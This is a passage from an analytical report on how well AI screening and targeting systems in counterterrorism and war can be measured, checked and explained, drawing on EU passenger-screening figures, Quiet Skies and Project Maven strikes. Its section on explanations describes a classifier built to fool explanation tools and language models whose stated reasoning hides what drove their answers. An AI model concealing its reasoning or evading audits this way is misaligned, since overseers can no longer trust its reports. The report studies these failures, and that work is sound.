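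Sensitivity is harder to measure, because the threats a system misses are among the people it didn't flag, whom nobody investigates. Agencies therefore measure it on threats they already know about, and they know of few. SKYNET's range of 18 to 90 percent is based on catching four of seven couriers. If its sensitivity were 18 percent, it would have a 2.5 percent chance of catching four or more, and if it were 90 percent, it would have the same chance of catching four or fewer. To estimate sensitivity to within ten percentage points either way, an agency needs about 100 known threats that resemble the unknown ones.

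So with enough time, an agency could estimate its false positive rate reasonably well, but it could estimate its sensitivity only for the kinds of terrorist it already catches. It could also investigate a random sample of flagged people to estimate directly what share of them are threats (the positive predictive value), without knowing either rate or the base rate. If it investigated 300 of them thoroughly and found no threats, that share would almost certainly be below 1 percent.

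### What happened to flagged air passengers in Europe

European passenger screening provides the closest thing to such a public count. Under a 2016 EU directive, airlines send their booking data, known as passenger name records (PNR), to a special unit in each member state. The unit compares every passenger with police databases and watchlists. It also applies "pre-determined criteria", which are rules describing suspicious bookings, such as a last-minute ticket bought with cash on a route that drug traffickers use. A staff member must review each match before the unit sends it to the police or another authority. Much of this screening involves looking up names, not scoring passengers with a machine-learning model, but the rarity of real threats affects the error rate in the same way.

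The European Commission (2020) published EU-wide rates in its review of the scheme's first two years. It is now conducting an evaluation that may produce newer ones (European Commission, *Passenger name record (PNR)*). The German federal government gave parliament more recent figures for Germany in *Sachstand und Gesetzgebungsvorhaben zur Fluggastdatenspeicherung in Deutschland* (Bundesregierung, 2025), which covers 2024, and *Verarbeitung von Fluggastdaten in Deutschland im Jahr 2025* (Bundesregierung, 2026). The German percentages below are calculated from the government's counts of cases and passengers.

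| | Flagged automatically, as a share of passengers | Passed on after human review, as a share of passengers | Share of flags that reviewers discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, 2018 | 0.25% | 0.04% | 84% |
| EU, 2019 | 0.59% | 0.11% | 81% |
| Germany, 2024 | 0.14% | 0.059% | 58% |
| Germany, 2025 | 0.14% | 0.057% | 59% |

At the EU's 2019 rates, 10 million passengers would produce 59,000 flags, of which 11,000 would remain after human review. In *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), the Court of Justice of the EU wrote that "at least five out of six" matches in 2018 and 2019 proved wrong, which fits the 2018 figures but slightly overstates the error rate for 2019. The court upheld the scheme under strict conditions, relying heavily on the human review.

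The European Commission regards the small percentages as evidence that the systems are targeted and leave the vast majority of honest travellers alone. *Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU's highest court*, by the digital rights network EDRi, argues that five wrong matches in six should be ample evidence that the automated analysis is unsuitable for preventing terrorism. The two sides divide the same errors by different totals. In 2019 reviewers discarded flags on about 0.48 percent of all passengers, and those made up 81 percent of all flags. The first figure helps a passenger judge how likely the system is to flag them by mistake, while an official deciding whether to trust a flag needs the second.

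Neither number is the share of flagged people who were innocent, because a "confirmed" match can still involve an innocent person. The Commission's example of a false match is a passenger who has the same name as someone in a database. A reviewer can clear that passenger by comparing birth dates, which are the kind of new evidence a second test requires. But if the database entry is a mistake, as Rahinah Ibrahim's was, the reviewer will find that the passenger is the listed person and pass the match on. With a pattern match, the reviewer may have little to check except the booking that triggered the rule.

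The scheme covers serious crime as well as terrorism, so a confirmed match may be a drug smuggler or a fugitive. The Commission describes a traveller whom the criteria flagged as possibly heading for a terrorist training camp, and whose involvement in a violent extremist organisation was later confirmed. This case is good evidence that such rules can find such a person, but it does not show how often they do. The EDPB, the board of EU data protection authorities, objected that the Commission's few case studies had to be seen against the sheer mass of data processed.

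The German figures also cover what the police did. In 2025 the system processed 176.9 million passengers, counting frequent flyers more than once. Database comparisons flagged 242,427 cases, and pattern comparisons flagged 4,615. Staff confirmed 100,406 of the total and passed them on. Border police and customs then found the wanted person and took action 12,819 times, about 5 percent of all flagged cases. These actions included 5,408 open checks, 2,549 covert checks or observations, and 1,556 arrests.

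The other 95 percent cannot be counted as false alarms, because the government has not evaluated what followed from 76,204 alerts about wanted objects, and some people who book a flight never board it. The 1,556 people arrested were already wanted by the police, and the system matched them to existing alerts requesting their arrest, so the arrests do not count as successes in predicting terrorism. The government has no finer breakdown of the alerts, so the arrests for terrorism could be any small part of the total.

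The pattern cases come closest to the AI systems this report covers, because a pattern can flag someone nobody suspected. In October 2025 Germany was running 83 patterns, 53 for the federal police and 27 for customs. The government did not say how many of the 4,615 cases passed review or what happened to them. Comparing Germany's 41 percent confirmation rate with the EU's earlier 19 percent isn't very informative, because Germany may have better filters, different databases or more lenient reviewers, and the totals don't show which.

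Screening units often don't know how many of the people they flag are innocent. The Commission found that authorities in some member states told the units little about what happened after a transfer, citing confidentiality, data protection and ongoing investigations. The units' staff wanted this feedback to improve their rules. Without it, they can't calculate a positive predictive value, even for internal use.

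### When a flag is only a lead

A defender of screening can accept the arithmetic and reply that flags are acceptable as leads even if most of them are wrong. In support of this use, McKendrick argues that good prediction directs scarce resources to the people most likely to be dangerous and could reduce the number of citizens who face more invasive monitoring.

In the worked example, the 10,090 flagged travellers include 90 threats, while the same number chosen at random would be expected to include 0.1. If each flag leads to a ten-minute conversation at the gate, the questioning takes about 1,700 hours, or 19 hours for each threat among those questioned, and 10,000 innocent travellers lose ten minutes each. Many people would think this well worth doing, and a positive predictive value of 0.9 percent is not a reason to reject it.

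The conversation can also serve as the second test. The odds can change a great deal if the officer learns something that was not in the booking, such as who is meeting the passenger and why, but not if the officer only rereads the booking.

If the agency detained everyone flagged for a day, it would lock up 10,000 innocent people, or 111 for each threat, and together they would lose about 27 years. If it revoked their visas, the same 10,000 could lose a job or a university place. If a military force treated the flags as targets, it would kill 10,000 innocent people to stop 90 threats. The error rate is the same in all three cases, and McKendrick defends predictive analysis on the condition that the law sensibly limits what may follow from its results.

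If we judge each action by weighing harm against benefit, acting on a flag alone is justified when stopping one threat matters more than what the action does to 111 innocent people. This test would easily justify questioning. It might also justify a day's detention if each of the 90 really meant to bring down an aircraft, and many people stop trusting the method at that point. Legal standards such as reasonable suspicion depend instead on the grounds for suspecting the particular person. A 1 in 112 chance is a weak ground for detaining anyone, however terrible the attack would be.

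Privacy International goes further. It told a UN side event that AI assessments alone should never count as a basis for reasonable suspicion because they are probabilistic. That reasoning would also rule out informants and eyewitnesses, who are fallible too but on whose word police may act. The stronger argument is that an officer can often find out how reliable an informant has been, whereas for most of these systems nobody has published the share of flags that turned out to be right. The case against relying on flags would be harder to make if an agency could show that 90 percent were right for people in a given situation, but it is easy to make when the figure is 0.9 percent or there is no figure.

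Even when officers treat flags only as leads, the wrong ones do more harm than a ten-minute conversation suggests. Staff have to process them, and the German unit, which has 100 posts, received about 247,000 cases in 2025. Errors can also recur for the same travellers, because a woman who shares her name with a fugitive will still have that name on her next trip, and a trader whose route resembles a smuggler's will keep using it. The 10,000 false alarms in a year could therefore involve a few thousand people whom officers stop repeatedly.

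## Can the outcome of an action show that it was justified?

An agency that has never measured its error rate may still defend acting on an AI system's flag by pointing out that no attack followed. One result can't settle whether the action was sound, because a decision can turn out well or badly whether or not it was made carefully. A long record of results would be much better evidence, just as a weather forecaster's record shows whether to trust the forecasts. But someone would have to find out what was true in each case, which in counterterrorism is often impossible or not done.

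### The attack nobody sees

Acting on a prediction of an attack can change whether the attack happens, whereas a weather forecast doesn't affect the weather. Suppose software predicts that a man will attack a railway station, and police detain him because of it. Officials will see no attack whether the detention stopped him or he never meant to attack.

"No attack" is certain whether or not the man is a threat, so it doesn't change the odds that he is one. If a state locked up all 10,090 flagged travellers in the airport example, none of them would blow up a plane that week, but the same would be true if it locked up 10,090 people chosen at random.

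National attack figures don't help much either, because attacks are rare. If a country suffers two a year on average and they occur independently, about one year in seven will pass without any, even if the agencies change nothing.

Investigators' findings can be far more informative than a month without an attack. A bomb in a flat is strong evidence that the tenant is a plotter. Finding nothing is weaker evidence of innocence, because a careful plotter keeps nothing at home. But investigating takes work, and an agency that treats the absence of an attack as confirmation that its action was justified has little reason to do it.

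### People whom nobody checks

A bank learns whether the people it lends to repay their loans, but not whether those it turned away would have. Researchers call this the *selective labels problem*, in which an earlier decision determines which cases get a true answer. An airport agency doesn't get true answers for the passengers it lets through without further checks, so a rule can miss an entire kind of plotter without the agency's records showing it.

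For more than a decade, the US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) ran Quiet Skies, a programme that flagged air passengers who were not on any watchlist. Its rules were based on travel patterns and intelligence, and were as hard to check as a machine-learning model. Flagged passengers got extra searches, and air marshals followed some of them onto flights and noted whether they slept or fidgeted. In August 2018, The Boston Globe reported that marshals had watched about 5,000 US citizens since March, and that TSA officials had told congressional staff that none of them merited further scrutiny.

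Finding no threats among 5,000 monitored passengers is weak evidence that the rules for selecting them failed. If one traveller in 100,000 is a threat, 5,000 random passengers would include 0.05 threats on average. Rules ten times better than chance would raise this to 0.5, and the marshals would still probably find nobody. Rules a hundred times better than chance would raise it to five, so finding none would be surprising if marshals can recognise a terrorist from his behaviour on a flight.

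The inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, in *TSA Needs to Improve Management of the Quiet Skies Program* (2020), found that TSA had not developed goals and measures to show whether the programme worked. Kristi Noem, then homeland security secretary, ended it in June 2025. She said that it had cost about $200 million a year without stopping a single terrorist attack, and that the previous administration had used it against political opponents and to benefit friends. The political charge, if true, would be reason enough to end the programme. Her claim that it stopped no attacks is as hard to verify as a claim that it stopped some, because nobody could have seen an attack that the extra searches deterred, but TSA had no measurements with which to answer her.

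### Who decides what the dead were

The organisation that carries out a strike usually also determines whom it killed. The Pentagon, now called the Department of War, describes its method in its *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties* for 2025. Reviewers record civilian casualties if they find it "more likely than not" that a US operation caused them. They leave out civilians who lost their legal protection by taking part in hostilities.

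This kind of test can be reasonable in each case and still give a badly wrong total. Suppose ten men die in ten separate strikes and, on the evidence, each had a 40 percent chance of being a civilian. The expected number of civilian deaths is four, but the official count would be zero.

How the dead are classified can matter even more. The department found no civilian casualties in its 2025 strikes on boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific, while The Intercept's *Total Whitewash* (2026) counts more than 120 civilians killed. The deaths are undisputed, but the administration calls the dead "narcoterrorists", while The Intercept reports that experts call the attacks extrajudicial killings or murder. The Intercept also reports that a senior officer said in a classified briefing that some people killed in the first strike may have been victims of human trafficking.

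The US military sometimes concludes that its own actions killed civilians. The Department of War accepts that three strikes in Yemen killed 153 civilians. It also accepts that US Africa Command (AFRICOM) killed a teenage boy in Somalia on April 1, 2018, in addition to the woman and child whom AFRICOM had already admitted killing. Reviewers reexamined the footage and interviewed more people after civil society groups sent new information. That correction took seven years. The Intercept (2020) reported that AFRICOM had by then accepted only the woman and child as civilian casualties from more than a decade of operations in Somalia, although its own documents listed allegations of harm to at least 18 civilians in the first half of 2019 alone.

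Outside counts have their own errors. In *US Forces in Somalia*, Airwars, a British group that monitors civilian harm, estimates that US action killed 91 to 167 civilians, while the US had confirmed five such deaths. The estimate includes local reports that Airwars judges to be fair. According to an analysis on Hiiraan Online, a Somali news site, broad criteria help to catch covert American strikes but can also attribute other forces' strikes to the United States. Such mistakes could explain part of the difference, but they would have to account for at least 86 deaths to explain all of it.

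### How a verdict becomes training data

These classifications can do further damage if an agency uses them as labels. Suppose an agency detains 200 people a year from a population in which 1 person in 1,000 is a threat. Threats are equally common among people who own one phone and people who own two. But the interrogators find two phones suspicious, and they label a detainee "terrorist" whenever they can't rule it out. They give that label to 60 percent of detainees with two phones and 20 percent of those with one.

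In the first year the agency detains 100 people from each group. It then trains software on the results. The software gives two-phone owners higher scores because the label "terrorist" is three times as common among them, and the agency shifts its detentions toward them.

| Year | Detainees with two phones | Detainees with one phone | Labelled "terrorist" | Apparent success rate | Real threats expected |
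|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 80 | 40% | 0.2 |
| 2 | 150 | 50 | 100 | 50% | 0.2 |
| 3 | 200 | 0 | 120 | 60% | 0.2 |

The system appears to improve every year, yet it finds no more threats than a random draw would. Testing it on new cases wouldn't reveal this, because the interrogators label those in the same way. By the third year the agency has stopped detaining people with one phone, so it no longer collects the cases that might have revealed the mistake. An independent investigator could expose it by examining a random sample of the people labelled "terrorist" without knowing how many phones they had.

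SKYNET's extra training cases, which came from earlier analysts' reports, had some of this weakness. Agencies mostly keep secret how often they train software on their own verdicts about the people they have detained or killed.

### Project Maven in Somalia

A recent attempt to measure how an AI system affected civilians faced several of these difficulties. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation that Airwars published with The Intercept, examined the US campaign against al-Shabaab, an Islamist insurgent group in Somalia. According to Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* (2026), the Pentagon's Maven software reached an American base there in December 2017. Shabibi compared the strikes Airwars attributes to US forces in the two years before that month with those in the two years after.

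Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the figures from The Intercept's version. The deaths per strike in the last row are calculated from these figures.

| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, at minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |
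| Minimum civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

The increase in strikes accounts for most of the increase in deaths. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so the higher rate accounts for only about 19 of the 54 additional deaths. The share of strikes that harmed civilians rose from roughly nine in 64 to a little over 30 in 153, but with samples this small, that difference could easily be due to chance.

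The rules for strikes also changed. The Intercept (2019) reported that in March 2017 President Trump designated parts of Somalia as "areas of active hostilities". Until then, US forces had needed near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. Bot Mutiny adds that lower-ranking commanders gained the power to approve strikes and that the military relied more on private contractors. These changes could have led to more strikes and more harm per strike without any software.

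The timing also makes the comparison harder. The looser rules were already in force for the last nine months of the "before" period, and the "after" period includes an unknown stretch when Maven was not in use. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Manson's book, recounts that the special operators in Somalia at first found Maven useless and disconnected it. The figures are therefore compatible with Maven having made things worse, having had no effect, or having saved some lives in a campaign that was becoming more dangerous for civilians.

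Shabibi concludes that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. This conclusion is well supported and is a fair reply to anyone who cites Maven's record as proof of precision. The Intercept's headline, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, is literally true but could lead readers to think that AI caused the rise. The article itself disclaims that reading, saying that drawing firm conclusions is "nigh impossible" because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI.

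The Pentagon may not know whether AI was used in a particular strike. In February 2024 a US airstrike in Iraq killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. That month the chief technology officer of US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs operations in the Middle East, said that the AI system Maven had helped to identify the targets of that night's strikes. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) reports that a spokesperson first said there was no indication of AI use in the strike that killed al-Rawi, and then that the military had "no way of knowing" whether that strike was among those the officer had described.

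### The van near Baghdadi's compound

A single well-documented strike can show more than a national total. On October 26, 2019, American special forces raided the hideout of Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the Syrian village of Barisha. Most of the surveillance focused on the compound. Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack, according to Shabibi.

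Helicopters fired on a van carrying three men. Barakat Ahmad Barakat, the survivor, says that two friends were driving him home from work at an olive press. The attack killed both friends, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo, and Barakat lost his right arm.

As far as anyone knows, the software correctly detected a vehicle, so a test of Maven's detection accuracy would have counted this as a success. The judgement that the men inside were hostile came from the troops, who made it within about a minute of seeing the van approach.

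The military's first review, dated June 2020, cleared the troops and classed the men as combatants who had ignored warning shots. It became public only because the broadcaster NPR sued for it. NPR's *Pentagon files reveal flaws in U.S. claims about Syrian casualties* (2023) found that an aircraft had fired the warning shots 15 to 20 metres in front of the van, seconds before the strike. Even at 15 miles an hour, the driver had only two or three seconds to react on an unlit road.

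Other evidence against the men was also thin. A pilot had taken an explosion as a sign of weapons on board, but the reviewers later couldn't tell what the explosion was. An analyst recommended a top-secret annex with whatever intelligence showed that the men were fighters, but CENTCOM found no record that anyone had written it. The reviewers apparently never contacted Barakat. They also questioned photographs of the van because the files lacked metadata showing when and where they were taken. Social media services routinely strip out that information. An Airwars researcher writes in Just Security's *Baghdadi Raid Documents Suggest New US Standards for Assessing Civilian Harm* that the group had found no such objection in some 1,300 earlier reviews.

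Ryan Goodman, a former Pentagon legal adviser, told NPR that the review focused on whether the troops acted reasonably on the information they had, and did not properly assess whether they had mistaken civilians for fighters. By his account, the review mainly examined whether the strike was reasonable, yet it announced that the strike was correct. Soldiers may have a reason to fire on a van that keeps coming after warning shots even if its driver is a civilian.

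CENTCOM later opened a second review, which it told NPR was nearly finished and would produce a "final determination" of the men's status (*The Pentagon is reinvestigating if troops killed civilians*, 2024). Shabibi reports that the results were never released. Maven's part in the raid became public only with Manson's book in 2026, so outsiders who had studied the strike for more than six years didn't know to ask about it.

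### What it took to check the Kabul strike

On August 29, 2021, during the withdrawal from Afghanistan, an American drone fired a missile at a car in Kabul that the military believed was carrying a bomb. The strike killed Zamarai Ahmadi, who worked for a US charity, and nine relatives, seven of them children, as Common Dreams recounts. Kraus notes that Maven played no part in the strike. The military at first defended the strike, citing a secondary explosion as evidence of a bomb, as its reviewers had done after Barisha.

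The New York Times article *In U.S. Drone Strike, Evidence Suggests No ISIS Bomb* (2021) reconstructed Ahmadi's last day. Reporters interviewed his colleagues and relatives, visited the site, and obtained security-camera footage from the charity's office that showed him loading containers of water. Weapons experts who studied photos and videos of the scene saw no sign of a second blast. On September 17, less than three weeks after the strike, the Pentagon admitted it had killed ten civilians.

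The reporters could do this because they could reach the site within days, the names and workplaces of the dead were known, and a camera that the military did not control had filmed the supposed bomb. Most investigators of strikes lack these advantages. The reporters also directly checked the inference that had led to the strike, that the containers held explosives, which a body count alone would not have done. In Barisha there was a survivor, and a charity later supplied receipts for the olives Barakat had been transporting, but nobody has produced footage from inside the van.

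### Does AI spare civilians?

People who build military AI often claim that it makes strikes more precise. The best argument for this is that civilians die because people overlook something a camera or database has already recorded, and software can inspect every frame of a video and every entry on a list without getting tired. *Point, click, destroy* (2026), another review of Manson's book, describes a drone strike that American forces were about to launch when an analyst noticed a shepherd walking into view. The analyst had taken 40 seconds to spot the shepherd. When the team ran Maven on the same video, it did so in less than a second.

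The Kabul strike also fits the argument. Kraus reports that one Maven team member asserted the ten victims would have lived if the deployment of AI on drone cameras had not been delayed. The Air Force inspector general found that the drone's video had shown a child at the scene about two minutes before the launch, but that the child was easy to miss in real time. A program that marks people on the screen might have detected the child.

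AI can also check a target's surroundings. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* describes a tool from Palantir, the company behind the Maven Smart System. The tool searches a chosen radius around a proposed target for schools, hospitals and other protected sites. Because the official no-strike list can be out of date, Palantir wants to add sources such as phone locations and recent photographs. Few human teams could search all these sources for every target.

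These are good reasons to expect fewer civilian deaths *per strike*, if commanders act on the warnings and apply the same standard as before. But the shepherd is one case, and nobody has published how often an analyst saw a civilian whom the software missed. Better detection also doesn't stop people from mistaking civilians for fighters. In Barisha, detection brought the van to the commander's attention, and the attack followed.

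Total civilian deaths can also rise while deaths per strike fall. If AI halves the civilian deaths per strike but commanders carry out three times as many strikes, 50 percent more civilians die. Lauren Spink of the Center for Civilians in Conflict told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the speed AI offers is in tension with the need to assess who is near a target. The extra strikes may hit real enemies who would otherwise have killed people, but anyone defending the strikes on that basis needs separate evidence for it.

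One test would use recorded drone footage in which investigators have already established who was present. Researchers would randomly assign analysts to work with or without the software, then count how many civilians each group noticed and how often each wrongly called someone hostile. This test would be cheap and endanger no one, but it couldn't show whether faster targeting leads to more strikes.

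To test whether AI reduces civilian deaths, researchers would need data from real operations. The military would have to log the use of AI in every strike and introduce the software in some units before others, under the same rules of engagement. People who didn't know which strikes had used AI would then classify the dead as civilians or combatants, and researchers would compare civilian deaths per strike and in total. If AI cut the share of strikes that harm civilians from 1 in 7 to 1 in 14, researchers would need about 290 strikes with AI and 290 without to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, compared with the 64 and 153 strikes in the Airwars data.

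The American military is losing much of its capacity to assess civilian harm. *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (The Intercept, 2026) reports that CENTCOM's civilian harm team has shrunk from ten people to one, and that the Pentagon's civilian protection centre scrapped a records database while developing an AI assistant to speed up its work. In 2025, AFRICOM stopped publishing casualty estimates for its strikes. By December 3, 2026, it had acknowledged 106 airstrikes in Somalia that year, according to *US Announces Two More Airstrikes in Somalia* (DeCamp, 2026).

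## What is hidden, from whom, and do explanations reveal it?

When the outcome of an action doesn't show whether it was justified, a reviewer has to examine the reasons for it. Müller (2025) argues in *Deep opacity in AI* that people who ask why a system made a decision want a justification, not only a list of causes. A complete record of a model's calculations would show what caused a flag, but it might not contain a good reason for acting on it.

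### Complexity, secrecy and confidentiality

A large neural network turns its input into an output using millions or billions of numbers set during training. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, point out that even an expert may be unable to follow such a model, simply because it has so many parts.

Official secrecy is different because someone does know the answer. For example, the military knew of Maven's part in the Baghdadi raid long before outsiders did. Vendor confidentiality can keep training data or test results even from the government. Privacy International (2025) says the roles of agencies and companies in counterterrorism are often overlapping and ill-defined, and that some states build systems that depend entirely on one supplier.

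Müller calls opacity "shallow" when the institution using a system could find out the reasons and tell the person affected. Opacity caused by secrecy or confidentiality is usually shallow, so a decision to disclose can end it, but disclosure does not make a complex model understandable. The table shows what each obstacle typically hides, though the details depend on national law and the contract.

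| Who | Complexity | Official secrecy | Vendor's confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Sees the score but can't follow the calculation | May lack clearance for the report behind an entry | Sees the screen, but not the training data or test results |
| Commander | Gets a summary of something the operator couldn't follow either | Usually has access, but another agency may withhold its sources | Relies on the company's account of what the system can do |
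| Oversight body | Needs engineers and a saved copy of the model | Sees what its legal powers allow | May have power over the agency but not over its supplier |
| Court | Needs an expert witness | May see only what the government files | May face a claim of trade secrets |
| Affected person | Couldn't follow the calculation even with full access | May not know that a flag exists | Can't have an independent expert examine the software |

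### Four explanations of one flag

Engineers have developed several ways to explain an output. Imagine software that scores phones from 0 to 100 for how closely they resemble couriers' phones, and flags those above 90. It flags a man who sells spare parts on both sides of a border. He travels overnight to a border town every week and swaps SIM cards there to avoid expensive foreign calls. He is innocent. His score depends on these two habits:

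| Overnight border trips | SIM swaps | Score |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 20 |
| Yes | No | 30 |
| No | Yes | 40 |
| Yes | Yes | 95 |

*Feature attribution* divides a score among the inputs. A common version, the Shapley value, adds the inputs one at a time in every possible order and averages how much each one raises the score. The trips add 10 points if they come first (from 20 to 30) and 55 if they come second (from 40 to 95), so their value is 32.5. The SIM swaps add 20 if they come first and 65 if they come second, so their value is 42.5. The two values add up to 75, the total rise from 20 to 95.

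These two values show an officer which habits mattered, but not that either habit alone would have fallen far short of a flag. The values also depend on the phone used for comparison, which here shows neither habit. If the software instead compared the man's phone with another trader's phone that shows both habits, both values would be zero, because nothing distinguishes the two phones. The officer could take "42.5 points for SIM swaps" as strong evidence against a man whose phone looks exactly like those of his innocent competitors.

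A *counterfactual explanation* describes a change that would have removed the flag. For example, the trader would have scored 30 without the SIM swaps. This is probably the easiest explanation for him to contest, since he can explain why he swaps cards or show that the record is wrong. But he would also have scored 40 without the trips, and the tool's designer decides which of these explanations he hears. A real courier could also use the explanation to avoid being flagged again, so agencies have a legitimate reason not to give out such explanations freely.

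Some models are *simple enough to read*. In this case the whole model could be one rule that flags any phone with weekly overnight trips to the border and regular SIM swaps. Anyone who knows the border would notice that this rule flags traders. SKYNET's random forest was not readable in this way, because a person can follow one decision tree but not the combined vote of many. A readable model may be less accurate than a complex one, although the difference is sometimes small.

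A language model can provide *written reasoning*, for example that the phone shows "regular travel and SIM rotation consistent with courier tradecraft". This is easier to read than a list of values, but "tradecraft" adds an interpretation that the score does not contain. If an analyst's note in the file had already called the man a courier, that note might have influenced the model's output without appearing in the reasoning.

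None of these explanations settles whether the trader is a courier. They are most useful for helping an officer decide what to check, such as whether the trader has invoices from the border town.

### Does the explanation match the computation?

An explanation is *faithful* if it describes what produced the output. The Shapley values above are exact, but calculating them exactly for a model with 80 features, as SKYNET had, can involve about 10^24 combinations of features. Shortcuts exist for decision trees, but general-purpose tools estimate the values by testing the model on a sample of artificial cases.

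A dishonest developer can build a model that misleads explanation tools. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) describes a classifier that decided real cases by race. It recognised the artificial cases that two popular explanation tools use and gave harmless answers to those. The tools then attributed its decisions to irrelevant features. An agency that accepts a vendor's explanations without access to the model is therefore trusting the vendor about both the model and the explanations.

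A language model's written reasoning can misrepresent how it reached its answer, even if nobody intended it to. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had very probably caused the switch. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning in 25 percent of these cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39 percent. Reasoning that left out the hint was usually longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so length is not evidence that an explanation is faithful.

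Newer models may do better or worse. The experiment also covered quiz questions, where the researchers had planted the hint themselves and so knew what to look for. In an intelligence file, an earlier analyst's suspicion is the equivalent of a hint. If a model repeats that suspicion but cites only the phone data, a reader will think that two independent sources agree.

A model's account of its own method can also be wrong on trivial tasks. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., 2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the size of the sum while another worked out the last digit. But when the model was asked how it got the answer, its response described carrying the one, the method taught in school.

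A model's written reasoning can still be useful evidence. If it includes a man's religion as a reason for suspicion, a checker should take that seriously. But the checker cannot conclude that religion played no part just because the reasoning doesn't mention it.

### Do explanations help people reject wrong advice?

A faithful explanation is of little use if people accept the advice regardless. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment in which 308 people answered factual questions with the help of a language model, whose answers came with or without explanations and sources. Explanations made people rely more on the model, whether it was right or wrong. People relied less on wrong answers when the model provided sources or when its explanation contradicted itself.

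*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2025) also found that participants were more confident in answers with longer explanations, even when the extra length did not make the answers more accurate. Their judgement improved when the researchers changed the wording to reflect how confident the model was.

Older kinds of explanation have had the same effect. In *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) gave people AI advice on law-school admission questions and on whether reviews were positive. The advice improved their results. Adding explanations did not improve them further, but it made people more likely to accept the advice whether or not it was correct.

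The participants were not trained analysts, and nobody's life depended on their answers, so these effects may be larger or smaller in a targeting cell. The results still undermine the assumption that adding an explanation makes human review safer. An agency that wants to rely on explanations would have to test them on its own staff, using cases where the software is wrong.

### Language models in targeting

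The US military now uses language models in its operations. According to Just Security, the Wall Street Journal reported that the military used Anthropic's Claude in the January 2026 raid that captured Nicolás Maduro. C4ISRNET's *The unlikely role of Operation Epic Fury* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said in a court statement that xAI's Grok helped US forces use over 2,000 munitions against 2,000 targets in the first four days of the war with Iran. eWeek's *Elon Musk's Grok AI Helped Direct 2,000 US Strikes in Iran* reports that Grok was used within Maven, which had previously run on Claude.

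Maven had already been used in counterterrorism campaigns in Somalia and Iraq before the war with Iran, which was not a counterterrorism campaign. Stanley (2026) told Congress that Maven and a related data platform had enabled strikes on more than 13,000 targets in Iran. By September 2026, more than 100,000 personnel were using Maven, according to *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026).

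These figures don't show what the language models did. Grok might have summarised reports, ranked targets or written the case for striking them, and someone checking its work would need to ask different questions about each. Stanley also made his statement as part of an effort to get a lawsuit dismissed against a power plant that supplies Grok's data centres, so he had a reason to stress how useful the model was.

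*Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) reports that companies advertise language models to militaries for briefings, draft reports and "narrative explanations". Palantir says that users of its MetaConstellation platform can ask for clarification of an output in plain language. These functions could save analysts a great deal of reading, and a good summary might include a report that a tired analyst would have missed.

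But a fluent summary can also hide how weak the evidence is. It might turn "Score 95, threshold 90, investigate further" into "assessed to be a courier". Suppose a model condenses 40 reports on the spare-parts trader into one page and leaves out the only report that describes his business. Every sentence on the page could still be true. The analyst would have to read all 40 reports to notice the omission, which is the work the summary was supposed to save.

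Just Security warns that language models also sometimes invent information and citations. An analyst can discover an invented report by trying to open it, but it takes longer to discover that a real report doesn't support the sentence that cites it. The benefit of sources that Kim and colleagues found in their experiment therefore depends on whether analysts have the access and time to check them.

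Asking the model to justify its summary may not help, because the justification is more text from the same model. The model could have called the trader a courier because of an old watchlist entry in his file, but cited only his travel. An analyst could test this by removing the entry and running the model again several times. If the conclusion usually changes, the entry mattered, even if the model's justification didn't mention it.

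### A scoring guide that anyone can read

Readable rules avoid many of these problems, but they can still be wrong. In March 2025 President Trump invoked the Alien Enemies Act, a wartime law from 1798, against Tren de Aragua, a Venezuelan gang that the US government had designated a terrorist organisation. Officers used a points-based form to help decide who belonged to the gang. The form adds up points and compares the total with a threshold, as a very simple readable model would, though it is not an AI system.

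The form is attached to the Justice Department's *Guidance for Implementing the Alien Enemies Act* (2025). It lists 20 kinds of evidence in six categories, each worth between 2 and 10 points. A person with 8 or more points was "validated" as a member. Officers could validate someone with 6 or 7 points after consulting a supervisor and the immigration agency's lawyers. They were not to validate anyone with 5 or fewer points at that time.

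| Evidence | Points |
|---|---|
| Conviction for gang-related activity under certain laws | 10 |
| Admitting membership to an officer | 10 |
| Committing crimes with other members | 6 |
| Police or intelligence reporting that names the person as a member | 4 |
| Tattoos "denoting membership/loyalty" | 4 |
| Logos, drawings or clothing known to show allegiance | 4 |
| Living with known members | 2 |

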